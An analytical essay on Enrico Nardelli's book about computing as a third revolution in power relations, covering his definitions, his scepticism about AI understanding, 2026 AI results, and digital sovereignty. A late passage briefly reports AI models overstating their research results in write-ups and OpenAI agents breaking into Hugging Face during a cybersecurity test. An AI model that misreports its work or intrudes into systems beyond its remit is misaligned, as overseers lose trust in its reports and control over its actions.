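# Enrico Nardelli's La rivoluzione informatica and its account of digital power

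## The book and its thesis of a third revolution in power relations

*La rivoluzione informatica* is an Italian book by Enrico Nardelli, professor of informatics at the University of Rome "Tor Vergata", about computing and its effects on society. Themis published it in 2022 with the subtitle *Conoscenza, consapevolezza e potere nella società digitale* ("Knowledge, awareness and power in digital society"). Nardelli argues that computing is the third technology to overturn a relation of power, after the printing press and the industrial machine. He reasons that machines now do cognitive work that only people used to do.

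According to the publisher's description, Nardelli begins by explaining what informatics is and its key concepts. He then argues that every citizen should learn some of it, starting at school, and proposes a curriculum. He also covers the economy, the social effects of digital transformation, and Italy's need to control and govern its own digital infrastructure and data. The description leaves out the three revolutions, but Nardelli (2025) says in *Strolling through informatics #18* that he discusses the "revolution of power relations" at length in the book. The comparison with movable type and industry also appears in the abstract of his 2023 seminar on the book in Turin (Nexa Center for Internet and Society, *161° Mercoledì di Nexa*, 2023).

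Nardelli has both taught informatics and campaigned for it. He was president of Informatics Europe, the association of European university departments and research laboratories in informatics, from 2018 to 2023. Since March 2017 he has directed the laboratory "Informatica e Scuola" (Informatics and School), which he founded within CINI, the consortium of Italian universities for informatics. He has a stake in his thesis because it implies that every school should teach informatics alongside physics and biology.

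The idea is much older than the book. In *The unbearable disembodiedness of cognitive machines*, a chapter for a Springer volume on digital humanism, Nardelli (2021) traces it to a talk he gave in 2010 on why people misunderstand computer systems. He sketched it in two articles for the Italian press, in 2014 and 2016, and developed it in detail in 2018. In *Insegnare un'informatica socialmente responsabile*, a lecture in Milan in May 2022, Nardelli (2022) condensed it to a single slide with a date for each revolution.

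Readers who don't know Italian can follow the argument in a 2019 article, *Understanding Informatics to Govern the Digital Dimension of Society*, in the 2021 chapter, and in a long series of blog posts. Carotti, in *A passeggio con l'informatica*, announced the series as a kind of weekly course for the digital-state observatory of IRPA, an Italian institute for research on public administration. Nardelli says in the first post, *Strolling through informatics #0* (2024), that the series is based on the book, and in the last, *Strolling through informatics #33* (2025), he refers readers back to it. The posts came out between September 2024 and May 2025, so any sentence in them may be newer than the book.

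### The automatic processing of representations

Nardelli uses "informatics" for what English speakers mostly call computer science. In *Strolling through informatics #1*, Nardelli (2024) defines it as the discipline that studies "the automatic processing of representations" and explains each word in turn.

"Automatic" means that a machine does the job. For Nardelli, a machine always performs the same operations from the same starting conditions, with no awareness of what it is doing. In his example, people once made a woollen garment by shearing the sheep, spinning the wool, making the cloth, then cutting and sewing it, and machines now do all of that. "Processing" has its everyday meaning, turning one thing into another, as wool becomes a garment or 3 and 5 become 8.

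Nardelli uses "representation" where most people would say "data" or "information". For him, a datum is anything present to someone's consciousness, and a representation is the physical form a community gives it. The choice of sign is arbitrary. We write "5", the Romans wrote "V", and a computer stores 101. He avoids "information" because the word properly refers to data that reduce somebody's uncertainty. A party's share of the vote informs only a person who has not yet heard it, and a machine has no uncertainty to reduce. He also avoids "symbol" because a symbol points to a meaning, which only a human interpreter can supply. The string "camera" makes an English reader think of a device for taking photographs and an Italian reader think of a room, but for the computer it is only six characters.

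In *Strolling through informatics #5*, Nardelli (2024) uses an imaginary computer to show how a simple device can do something useful. It has numbered memory cells and only four instructions: stop, add one to a cell, jump to another instruction, and subtract one from a value if it is above zero or jump otherwise. He says these suffice for anything that any computer can compute. He then writes a program that counts the 2s in a row of 1s and 2s ending in 0. The program subtracts one from a value. If the result is zero, the value was a 1 and the program moves on. Otherwise, the value was a 2 and the program adds one to a counter.

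No part of this machine corresponds to the idea of two. Even the instruction "Go to" could be a number, such as 10, if the designer built the circuits so that 10 triggers the jump. The instruction means only the action the designer attached to it.

An error in an earlier post accidentally illustrates the same point. Nardelli invites readers to work through a small automaton that adds binary numbers. He takes 0101 as seven and 0011 as three, and says the answer will be 1010, or ten. But 0101 is five, so the automaton would correctly return 1000, or eight. Only a reader who knows what the digits were meant to represent can see that he meant 0111.

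Nardelli builds his term "cognitive machine" from these pieces. In *The Unbearable Disembodiedness of Cognitive Machines*, it refers to an automatic system that manipulates signs by following instructions, without knowing the meaning of either, and so transforms data in a way that matters to people. "Cognitive" describes the machine's task and does not imply an inner life. In the 2025 post, Nardelli stresses that he attributes no human-like cognitive capacity to these machines. He claims only that the functions they mechanically perform are analogous to purely logical and rational processes in people. He adds that people seldom manage to reason in a purely logical and rational way, because their minds are embodied.

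Nardelli has in mind throughout a contrast between cognitive and industrial machines. A diagram in *Insegnare informatica nella scuola*, his slides for Sicilian schools (Nardelli, 2022), places industrial machines under the physical world, whose sciences are physics, biology and chemistry, and cognitive machines under the digital world, whose science is informatics.

### Printing, industry, informatics

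In Nardelli's account, the same pattern has occurred three times in history. Something becomes replicable, production speeds up, society changes as a result, and an existing power gives way.

In the fifteenth century, movable type replicated texts and the knowledge in them. Printers could produce texts faster and more cheaply, and this technical change led to a social one, the much wider circulation of knowledge. Nardelli credits the spread of scientific, legal and literary learning with making society steadily more democratic. Printing also undermined the authority of the spoken word, because people no longer had to be in a certain place at a certain time to learn from a master, and anyone who could read had access to the knowledge at any distance, even centuries later.

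The industrial revolution of the eighteenth century made physical work replicable. Technically, machines produced goods faster, day and night, without people present, and could even produce other machines. Socially, people overcame old limits on movement and action. One person can move a hill of earth with a bulldozer, cross a country by car, or telephone someone on another continent. Nardelli is most explicit about which power gave way in an earlier Italian version of the argument, *Informatica e cittadino digitale*, where he writes that it was the power of nature, which humanity subjected and whose limits it went beyond.

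From the middle of the twentieth century, informatics made it possible to replicate what Nardelli calls "actionable knowledge" (*conoscenza in azione*, knowledge in action). This includes the static account of facts and relations that a book can hold, but also the continuous handling of data that pass between a subject and its surroundings. A software program can store, copy and run it. Nardelli calls a program "frozen action" that execution unlocks. People elsewhere can then combine it with other programs and adapt it to local needs. The technical change is faster data processing, and the social change is the generation of new knowledge. His examples include sorting lists of names, spotting ripe fruit and flawed fabric, and playing chess and go, at which computers now beat the world champions.

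In the third revolution, the power that gives way is that of human intelligence. Nardelli writes that people have always been the masters of their machines, and that something now challenges this supremacy for the first time. His wording later softened slightly. In the 2021 chapter he writes that the supremacy "is challenged", but in the 2025 post, written after ChatGPT appeared, only that it "risks being called into question".

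Nardelli describes programs as knowledge that can produce new knowledge automatically, without human intervention. This fits poorly with his own definitions. If a machine's output has meaning only for a human interpreter, then a program running alone produces new representations, which become knowledge when somebody reads and understands them. His claim still holds after this correction, because people do learn things from programs that no one knew before, and they learn them faster, but a person is needed at the end of the process.

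Nardelli marks the intervals between the revolutions by counting almost 800 million books printed in Europe over the two and a half centuries before the industrial revolution, and about 800 billion industrial machines made before the informatics revolution. Both figures appear in the 2022 lecture, the 2021 chapter and the earlier Italian chapter. He cites no source for the number of books, which works out at about 3.2 million copies a year, a reasonable number for a continent. In a footnote to the 2021 chapter, he says the number of machines is his own estimate and covers machines "of various kinds" made from around 1700 to about 1950, but he does not explain how he reached it.

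The machine figure is hard to believe. It means an average of 3.2 billion new machines a year, more than one for every person alive at the time. The total comes to roughly 320 machines for each of the 2.5 billion people living in 1950, which is possible only if very small and simple things count as machines. The two totals also differ by a neat factor of a thousand, which suggests a memory aid for lectures more than a measurement. Nardelli's argument does not depend on either number.

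### What "power" means in each case

The three revolutions may not be of the same kind, because "power" changes its meaning from one to the next. With printing, it has its ordinary political sense: some people had authority over others because they held knowledge that the others could get only from them. Nature has no such authority. It sets limits, and saying that industry broke nature's power means that people could now do things they could not do before. With informatics, human intelligence loses power as machines challenge it. Yet a cognitive machine, as Nardelli defines it, is unaware of what it does, so it can hardly take over a mastery it has no notion of.

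The idea of amplification raises a second difficulty. Nardelli wrote in 2019 that industrial machines amplify human physical strength and cognitive machines amplify human rational functions. Amplification makes people more capable in both cases, yet nature loses power in the first and human intelligence loses it in the second. Informatics can make people more capable while human intelligence loses power, but only if "the power of human intelligence" means something other than what human intelligence can achieve.

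Power here probably means exclusivity, the leverage a person has from holding something that nobody else can copy. That definition covers all three cases. Masters had this leverage as long as students had to come and listen to them, labourers had it as long as physical work needed human arms, and people who think for a living had it as long as thinking needed people. Copying removes the leverage each time, regardless of its effect on the total amount of learning, output or calculation. This definition fits Nardelli's emphasis on replicability better than his own list of losers does.

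It also changes the industrial case. If exclusivity is what matters, power passed in the eighteenth century from the people whose arms had been indispensable to the people who owned the machines. Nardelli comes close to this when he remarks that "human arms now are no longer needed", but he then names nature as the defeated party and leaves the factory owner out of his scheme. He mentions the owner elsewhere in the chapter, when he asks for digital systems that improve people's lives and do not merely enrich the "owner of steam".

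The informatics case has the same gap, but Nardelli's own illustration fills it. A slide in the 2022 lecture headed "Rapporti di potere" (power relations) is about tractors. Nardelli quotes reports that American farmers may not repair their own John Deere machines and must pay $230, plus $130 an hour, for a technician to come out and authorise a replacement part. This is again power in the political sense, held by a company over its customers through software, and human intelligence as such plays no part in it. The historical scheme therefore explains fairly well why replication upsets existing positions, but it explains much less about who ends up in the better ones. Nardelli addresses that question in his writing on the control of data and infrastructure.

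### The name of the revolution

Nardelli rejects the most popular label, "fourth industrial revolution", because he thinks computing is a different type of change from the earlier industrial revolutions. Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, wrote of a fourth industrial revolution in 2015, treating present-day technology as a continuation of industrial change. Nardelli grants that computing at first looked like a more advanced way of automating physical work and production. He says it took people a few decades to see that it acts on the cognitive level and not the physical one.

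He also has a practical reason, which goes back to the 2010 talk. People who think of a computer system as another piece of factory equipment expect to install it and be done. Nardelli complains that many Italian ministries still think this way, although a computerised service needs constant maintenance because the reality it deals with keeps changing.

Nardelli is not satisfied with the term "digital revolution" either. In 2019 he argued that the new kind of machine informatics lets people build matters more than the digital form data now take. In one of the 2024 posts he points out that the Babylonians already used digits to calculate astronomical orbits, and the Egyptians to calculate the area of fields.

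Nardelli's disagreement with Schwab is partly about how to count revolutions. Schwab divides the industrial age into several and Nardelli treats it as one, so Schwab's "fourth" revolution and Nardelli's "third" could describe the same events without contradiction. The more important disagreement is about which feature of computing should determine how it is classified, and here Nardelli's point about cognitive work is substantial.

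Some scholars are wary of the word "revolution" itself. Gabriele Balbi, a media historian at the Università della Svizzera italiana, argues that the story of the digital revolution works as an ideology (Balbi, 2023). By this he means a view of the world that seems to explain everything to nearly everyone and that steers behaviour, since nobody can very well oppose a revolution. He does not mean that the story is a lie. Balbi made the argument in *La rivoluzione digitale*, a talk at the Nexa Center in September 2023, five months after Nardelli had presented his book there. The talk does not mention Nardelli's book. It summarises Balbi's own research, published in Italian as *L'ultima ideologia* (Laterza, 2022), one of the readings in the Nexa Center for Internet and Society's *164° Mercoledì di Nexa* (2023), and in English as *The Digital Revolution* (2023).

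Balbi treats comparisons with earlier revolutions as a standard part of the story of the digital revolution. He quotes Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, who predicted in 1983 that the computer would probably affect people more than the industrial revolution had. Ten years later Louis Rossetto launched the magazine *Wired*, saying that the only parallel was probably the discovery of fire. In 2021 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, ranked artificial intelligence above fire, electricity and the internet. Balbi also lists five "mantras" about the revolution: that it is disruptive, total and global, irresistible, still to come, and permanent. He observes that even the critics rarely doubt that a revolution is taking place.

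Nardelli fits some of the pattern Balbi describes rather well. He compares computing with printing and steam, calls the successors to industrial machines "enormously more powerful", and told readers in May 2025 that it was useless to think of going back. He is also a critic who still uses the word "revolution", and he likes to quote the writer Evgeny Morozov, whom Balbi names as today's "digital heretic". In other respects he departs from the pattern. He dates the start of the revolution to the mid-twentieth century rather than treating it as always about to happen. And though he thinks the digital society is here to stay, he insists that its shape is a political choice, which is close to the opposite of what the ideology Balbi describes encourages people to believe.

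Balbi's history shows that people have compared computers to the great turning points of history for at least forty years, whatever computers could do at the time. The comparison to Gutenberg is therefore not evidence by itself, though Nardelli could still be right, since a salesman's cliché can be accurate. His case has to rest on the narrower claim that machines without understanding now do work for which people used to need understanding.

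## Artificial intelligence as machinery without understanding

*La rivoluzione informatica* came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The book was already on sale in the middle of that month. Nardelli's email signature in an exchange on the Nexa Center's mailing list links to a bookseller's page for it (Quintarelli and Nardelli, 2022).

Nardelli's 2021 chapter and May 2022 lecture show how he saw AI at the time. In the lecture, he compared it to the relational databases of the 1980s and 1990s, which became a standard component of other computer systems. He said cognitive machines were successfully replacing people at tasks that have little conceptual complexity and can be completely specified. One slide lists two things AI brings to ordinary people: automatic clocks in place of human brains, and a boost to their cognitive abilities.

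Nardelli makes four claims about AI, in the book and in later work. Machines process signs without understanding what they mean. They can adapt only to kinds of change that their designers foresaw. A society has no single best way of making decisions. People must keep the final say in decisions that affect other people. He usually presents these claims as a single view, but each needs its own argument, and the AI results of 2026 affect some much more than others.

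### Meaning is in the reader

Nardelli's view that machines don't grasp meaning follows almost directly from his definition of a representation, in which only a human interpreter can connect the signs to a meaning. When he discusses AI, he also explains why people find this so hard to believe, quoting the psychiatrist Irvin Yalom, who wrote that people look for meaning everywhere because their brains automatically group stimuli into patterns. When a text reads as if a sentient being wrote it, readers assume that one did.

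*Our children are not guinea pigs* (Nardelli, 2023) discusses a conversation with ChatGPT publicised by Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. A user posing as a 13-year-old girl told the chatbot that a friend 18 years older, whom she had met online, had invited her on a trip for her birthday. ChatGPT replied that it was "delighted" and added tips for making "the first time" unforgettable. Nardelli explains that the system works from statistics about which words plausibly follow which, so a fluent reply doesn't show that it has understood the situation. He concludes that "intelligence is in the brain of the reader" and that ChatGPT is unlikely to help anyone who doesn't already know the right answer.

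Nardelli kept this view as the systems improved. In February 2025 he called their conversational skill "objectively astounding", but held that they are competent only with the words that describe the world.

Nardelli blames part of the confusion on the term "artificial intelligence". In "artificial heart", he argues, the adjective describes what the thing is made of and the noun describes what it does, which is to pump blood. People therefore expect an artificial intelligence to do everything human intelligence does, but in a different material. Nardelli (2024), in *Artificial or mechanical, that's the question*, proposes "mechanical intelligence" instead, because "mechanical" describes how the thing operates. He compares calling a computer system an artificial intelligence to calling a submarine an artificial fish. A year earlier he had used the humorous name SALAMI, which Stefano Quintarelli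 coined from "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences" to keep expectations low. He doesn't think he can dislodge a term people have used for 70 years.

The submarine comes from a remark, attributed to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, that asking whether machines can think is about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim. Dijkstra was making a rather different point. A submarine crosses the ocean whatever we call its way of moving. Similarly, a better name for AI may lower people's expectations, but they can't learn from it what the systems can do.

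Nardelli (2025) argues in *Strolling through informatics #20* that human intelligence is embodied, and he draws three differences between people and machines from this. People share a human nature, so they can reach some agreement about what they perceive. They have emotions, which begin as physical reactions that keep the body in balance and which help them judge situations. They are also creative, through some interaction of body and consciousness that science has not yet explained. Machines have neither a body nor consciousness, so he thinks they cannot be creative. When an image generator seems creative, he writes, the creativity is in the request.

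Some of Nardelli's colleagues disagreed with him early on. In March 2023, during a discussion on the Nexa list about whether ChatGPT has a "theory of mind" (the ability to work out what others are thinking), he wrote that ChatGPT has only syntax and uses statistics to approximate semantics. Rob (2023) warned him not to dismiss the models' strengths along with their flaws, since they had gone from the level of a three-year-old to that of a nine-year-old in a few months. Another message on the list, *IA, lavoro, immaginari*, disputes the idea that language models work "without any reference to meaning". It argues that they rest on word embeddings, lists of numbers that training adjusts until words with similar uses have similar lists. The message calls this a way of assigning meaning to words, and quotes the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton against those who think it is "just statistics".

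The disagreement is about what meaning is. Embeddings capture a good deal of a word's meaning if that meaning lies in how people use the word and how it relates to other words, but not if meaning needs a connection to lived experience. Nardelli puts meaning in the human interpreter by definition, so nothing a machine does could prove him wrong. For the same reason, we can't use his claim to predict which tasks a machine will fail at. To predict those failures, he needs an argument about how machines learn.

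### Judges, lunch and spurious correlations

In both the chapter and the lecture, Nardelli uses a well-known study of judges to illustrate the danger of learning from data alone. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011), analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After a meal break, the rate returned to about 65%.

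Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard (2011) replied in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* that the order of the cases was not random. The parole board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners were less likely to get parole anyway, so the order could explain much of the decline even if hunger had no effect. Nardelli treats this reply as settling the matter, but Danziger and colleagues answered that the effect persisted when they took legal representation into account.

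According to *The Unbearable Disembodiedness of Cognitive Machines*, a machine that learned from the data without understanding the whole process "would have completely missed the point". A court that then used the machine to make decisions would turn a partial description of the past into a rigid rule for the future. Nardelli therefore approves of France's 2019 ban on analysing judges' activity.

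He is right about a machine that has only the times and the rulings. But a person with only that data would miss the explanation too, and human researchers were the first to link the pattern to meal breaks. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard did better because they found out how the board arranged its cases. A learning system whose data included legal representation could have picked up part of the explanation. The example therefore shows the danger of an incomplete dataset more than a weakness peculiar to machines. That danger is still serious, because any system that helps with such decisions has only the data somebody chose to record.

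Nardelli also argues more generally against learning from data without a theory. In 2008 Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, claimed that the abundance of data had made theories unnecessary, because algorithms could find the patterns and correlation could replace causation. Nardelli replies with a mathematical result from *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2016), by the computer scientists Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo. As Nardelli summarises it, for any given correlation there is a size beyond which every dataset contains it, even a dataset of random numbers, so larger datasets contain more meaningless correlations.

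The proof draws on Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies patterns found in every large enough structure. For example, a row of eight digits, each a 1 or a 2, can avoid having three equal digits at equal distances, as in 11221122, but a row of nine can't. If we add a 1 to 11221122, the first, fifth and ninth digits are all 1. If we add a 2, the last three digits are all 2. Every other row of nine also contains such a pattern, even if we produce it by tossing a coin.

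This is a good answer to Anderson, but it has less force against machine learning as people practise it. The theorem guarantees that a pattern exists, but not that it will continue. Developers usually hold back part of their data to check whether what the system has learned works on examples it has never seen. A rule found in a series of coin tosses will be right about half the time on new tosses, and its chance of getting the next 20 right is about one in a million. Most meaningless correlations fail this test, unless the developers try a great many rules on the same held-back data.

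The test misses some problems. Time since the last meal would also have predicted parole rulings quite well the following month, as long as the board kept its timetable. If the board had started to shuffle its cases, the prediction could have failed without warning.

Nardelli also concludes that machines can enrich the scientific method but never replace it. This conclusion goes well beyond the theorem, which is about searching for correlations and leaves open whether a machine could propose and test a theory.

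### Giant clocks

The parole timetable illustrates Nardelli's claim that machines can't cope with unforeseen change. In the 2021 chapter he calls them "giant clocks" that behave more or less the same way all the time. Machine learning gives them some room to adjust, but only within scenarios the designers have somehow foreseen. People can learn what they don't know, because millions of years of evolution have made them flexible. He concludes that we shouldn't let machines work alone unless we are sure we have thought of everything, and gives games as the model case. He also thinks computer systems need constant maintenance because they can't adapt to unforeseen change themselves.

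Nardelli (2025) repeats this claim in *The slop of generative AI*, quoting his statement in the book that cognitive machines "lack both the flexibility and adaptability" to change how they operate when circumstances change. He cites in support an MIT report, *State of AI in Business 2025*, according to which 95% of companies were getting no return on generative AI. The report identifies learning as the main obstacle, because most of the systems did not retain feedback or adapt to their context. However, it also says that the other 5% succeeded by having vendors tailor the tools to their work and data. These findings concern the products companies were buying in 2025 and are weak evidence of what machines can do in principle.

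Nardelli (2025), in *Strolling through informatics #25*, writes that a kilo and a half of human grey matter adapts to situations better, and far more cheaply, than the ton and a half of the Watson supercomputer. He adds that generative AI doesn't learn fully autonomously either, despite advertising claims.

The point about clocks rests on a more philosophical argument, which Nardelli takes from Longo's *Letter to Alan Turing* (2018). Longo calls it "computational madness" to apply Turing's distinction between hardware and software to living beings and society. DNA, for example, is its own hardware. A digital computer's world has none of the tiny fluctuations that matter a great deal in nature. Every program is an abstraction, and it is a mistake to take it for reality. A digital system restarted from the same conditions gives exactly the same result, which is physically absurd for many complex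 systems. Nardelli adds that describing a single human action might take infinitely many values, which no finite device could store.

These are good reasons not to mistake a person's data for the person, but they don't show that machines are predictable. The work of Henri Poincaré, a mathematician Longo himself cites, suggests the opposite. Poincaré found that a system can follow deterministic laws and still be impossible to predict, because very small differences grow. The same is true of a simple program that takes a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats. If two starting numbers differ only in the tenth decimal place, their results will typically be unrelated after about 35 steps. The program gives the same answer every time it starts from exactly the same number, but anyone who knows that number only approximately can't predict the result after that many steps.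 Large AI models are even harder to predict, since a slight change in a request can change the answer and developers often build in some randomness.

In the chapter, Nardelli cites work by Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann, who argue that Turing's original model is not enough for modern computing, where systems interact with outsiders, change their own programs and run without end. He takes this as a further sign of how different people are from machines. But these three features belong to the machines and make them less like clocks, which is another argument against the clock comparison.

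### The results of 2026

Nardelli's forecasts about AI have been mixed. In February 2025 he expected machines to be "soon" unsurpassed at purely rational analysis and deduction. Two months later, in *All the chickens (of AI's) are coming home to roost*, Nardelli (2025) cited language models' poor performance at mathematical reasoning and thought that the AI bubble would begin to deflate that year. In February 2026 Nardelli (2026) described generative AI as extremely useful for routine tasks in fields its users already master. He thought that major leaps in quality would require combining it with symbolic methods, which work with explicit logical rules, and that nobody could say when this would happen. That year he and Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, presented an open letter to the Italian Chamber of Deputies calling for a "realistic view" of AI (Fondazione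 Mondo Digitale, *Understanding AI, without illusions*, 2026).

The leap came within months. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the smallest total weight that connect all the points of a network. The algorithm makes no random choices and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, a combination researchers had sought for decades.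 Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers checked, simplified and clarified the work.

This work is much more complex than the tasks of "low conceptual complexity" in the 2022 lecture. The creativity is also hard to attribute to the request, which was little more than the problem itself. Nardelli could answer that real creativity needs a body, but then the word would no longer describe the quality of the ideas. His forecast about deduction, however, was good. He may also have been partly right about symbolic methods, since about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code that can be verified by a proof checker, which is a symbolic system (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

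The results are weaker evidence about adapting to change. In mathematics, as in chess, the rules stay the same while the machine works, and Nardelli has always accepted that machines can operate alone in such settings. OpenAI's designers knew that their model would meet mathematical problems, though they could not foresee its solutions. If "a mathematical problem" counts as a kind of change they foresaw, almost any novelty will count as foreseen, and the claim rules out very little. If the kinds have to be narrower, the claim is false.

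AI models have done less well at research with no fixed rules. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026), a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short, although they already had knowledge of the method. These results give Nardelli's view some support as a description of what machines could do in the autumn of 2026, but they don't show that machines can never do more.

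In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as METR (2026) describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. This is unlike anything a clock does, but the incident strongly supports Nardelli's warning against leaving machines to act alone.

### Decisions about people

The other two claims don't depend on how well machines adapt. Nardelli argues that every community has conflicting needs, that the job of politics is to find a synthesis between them, and that no calculation can produce one that is best for everyone. In the parole example, a board has to weigh the harm of keeping a harmless person in prison against the harm of releasing a dangerous one. Even a machine that predicted perfectly who will reoffend couldn't settle that choice, because people disagree about how much each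 harm matters.

Nardelli gives two reasons why people should have the final say. The first is that only embodied intelligence can make appropriate decisions about human beings, which depends on his view of what machines lack. The second is that the common good can come only from public debate. He suspects that some of those who want machines to govern would like to empty democracy of its meaning. The second reason is stronger because it would hold even for a machine that understood everything.

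This argument doesn't require a person to make every decision. A parliament could debate a rule, adopt it, and let a program apply it, as happens with much of the arithmetic of taxation. Nardelli has given different accounts of which decisions people must make. In the 2021 chapter he wants people to decide whatever affects others "directly or indirectly", which taken literally would include the timing of traffic lights. In 2025 he refers to decisions with significant consequences. The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism (May 2019), to which he contributed, asks for technology that serves democracy, inclusion, privacy and fairness. In Nardelli's summary, it says that human beings must make the decisions that affect individual or collective human rights. This is the narrowest of the three versions and the easiest to put into practice.

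A person who signs off on a machine's recommendation doesn't necessarily control the decision. Nardelli said of ChatGPT that people can't spot its mistakes unless they already know the answer, and the same is true of a judge who receives a recommendation from a machine. The better the recommendations usually are, the less reason a busy judge has to question one. There is also no equivalent for parole decisions of the software that mathematicians can use to check proofs.

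## Who controls data and digital systems

Nardelli argues from the power of machines over cognitive work to the power of some people over others. A judge who can't check a machine's recommendation, for example, depends on the people who built the machine and can alter it. Cognitive machines process representations, so whoever holds the representations and runs the machines has power over the people represented.

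### Digital doubles

Nardelli starts with the amount of data people store. People have recorded data for thousands of years, but for most of that time the records had little effect on how anyone lived. In a 2025 post, Nardelli quotes estimates that the world's stored data would reach 200 zettabytes that year, or about 25 terabytes per person. Much of this data is not about any particular person, but banks, employers and health services now deal with people largely through the records kept about them.

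In his 2019 article, Nardelli called such data our "digital doubles" and wrote that they are "exactly us". He asked what we would call rulers who sold their citizens to foreign powers, and whether anyone would give up a finger to buy a car. In the book he proposes amending article 2 of the Italian Constitution, which guarantees people inviolable rights both as individuals and in the social groups where their personality develops. He would add "digital contexts" to those groups. Article 2 also requires people to fulfil duties of solidarity, which would then apply online too.

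The phrase "exactly us" is hard to reconcile with the rest of Nardelli's thought. In the 2022 lecture, he said that data are a map and not the territory, and that people are much more than a few thousand values collected in the past. But his political point requires only that organisations act on the double, even when it is a poor likeness. If a bank's file wrongly shows an unpaid debt, for example, the real person doesn't get the loan.

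A different problem with the finger comparison is that someone who hands over data still has them, whereas a finger is gone. The person loses control over who else has a copy, and that control is very hard to regain.

Nardelli also moves from the holding of data to its use in steering behaviour. In *su cloud, sovranità digitale, formazione informatica e ruolo dello Stato*, an exchange on the Nexa mailing list, Nardelli (2021) pointed to Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook profiles for political campaigning. He thinks the scandal taught ordinary citizens that companies offering apparently normal services were watching them. The Nexa Center for Internet and Society's announcement of his 2023 talk adds that platforms are a means of covertly influencing people and widening inequality. He concludes that whoever controls data controls society. This is too strong because he gives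 no measure of how much this influence changes what people do, and a company can know a great deal about voters without being able to sway them.

Nardelli's last step is to explain why a few companies end up in control. A factory needs roughly twice the plant to double its output. In digital services, Nardelli argues, the means of production are essentially the brains of the people who write and update the software, and their cost hardly depends on the number of users. A service that costs €10 million a year to develop costs €10 per user with a million users, but ten cents per user with a hundred million. He names Uber and Airbnb as the most striking proof.

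Nardelli also encourages Italians by pointing out that a country can build software cheaply, without heavy investment in industrial plant. This low cost favours whoever already has the most users, so it helps newcomers much less than he suggests. He answers that informatics lets firms make money even in very small niches, which is plausible for specialised products but doesn't offer a way to displace a large platform.

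Nardelli uses music to show how a distributor can do well while most artists earn very little. Supporters of the "Long Tail" theory in the early 2000s expected the internet to give many niche authors and musicians a decent living, because it could find buyers for even the most obscure work. According to Nardelli's figures, 1.4% of artists on Spotify receive 90% of the artists' revenue, an average of $22,395 each per quarter. The other three million or so average $36 per quarter. Nobody can live on that, but three million such payments total more than $100 million, and the distributor earns a little on each.

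Nardelli objects to what several writers call "techno-feudalism", in which power rests on data as it once rested on land. He fears a return from the rule of law to the rule of individuals. He says he describes techno-feudalism more fully in the book. He doesn't object to high pay for rare talent, because audiences choose freely.

### A tractor waiting for permission

The feudal comparison fits the John Deere tractors in Nardelli's 2022 lecture much better than it fits services people can leave, such as a music subscription. Tractor owners can't authorise their own repairs. At the prices Nardelli quotes, they pay $620 for a technician who takes three hours to drive out and plug a connector into the tractor's USB port. The wait can cost more, because a machine worth half a million dollars stands idle while the crops are ready. Some farmers have resorted to hacked software from Ukraine. Nardelli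 then asks his audience to think of the smart control unit that runs the heating and the front door at home.

John Deere has power over the farmers because they need its software and can't get it elsewhere. Data about the farmers play little part. The company and the farmers are both American, so foreign control isn't the problem either. A legal right to repair their own machines would help the farmers a lot, but a national data store wouldn't help them. The example therefore supports Nardelli's concern about who controls digital systems, but not his national remedy.

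### Software that is never finished

Control over software lasts because software keeps needing changes. A payroll program, for instance, is correct only until the tax rules change. A clerk can read the new rules and adapt, but the program applies the old ones until somebody rewrites it. Since 2010, Nardelli has summed this up with the phrase "maintenance is the real implementation".

Nardelli blames many failed projects on the way organisations buy software. They write detailed requirements, choose the best bid, wait for the contractor to finish, test the result and start using it. Users see the system only at the end, when their needs have often changed. He quotes Will Roper, a procurement chief at the US Department of Defense, who said in 2018 that the method for buying ships and aeroplanes couldn't work for software because software is never finished.

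Nardelli prefers "agile" development, in which a small group of developers and users produces a first working core within weeks and then keeps revising it. He compares this to hiring, where a sensible employer takes someone who is good enough to start and will then learn, rather than waiting for the perfect candidate. He wants every official document on digital transformation to state the principle "no digitalization without representation", meaning that users must have a say in the systems they will have to use.

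An outside supplier can work this way too, so agile methods don't by themselves require in-house staff. Nardelli also argues that outsourcing always costs more in the end, because the organisation pays for each small adaptation that an employee would make in a fraction of the time. He gives no figures, and "always" can't be right, since a small town hall could hardly employ a specialist for every system it uses. But a supplier who alone understands a system can charge a good deal for changing it, and the customer finds it harder each year to leave.

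Nardelli's main case is Italian public offices. He writes that many ministries still automate one function at a time without considering how the whole organisation works. They have "generals" for digital transformation but no army, because they hire too few people with diplomas and degrees in informatics. MicroMega's *Sovranità tecnologica*, an article on Europe's technological dependence, adds that most public administrations would struggle to operate without systems licensed from companies such as Microsoft and Google.

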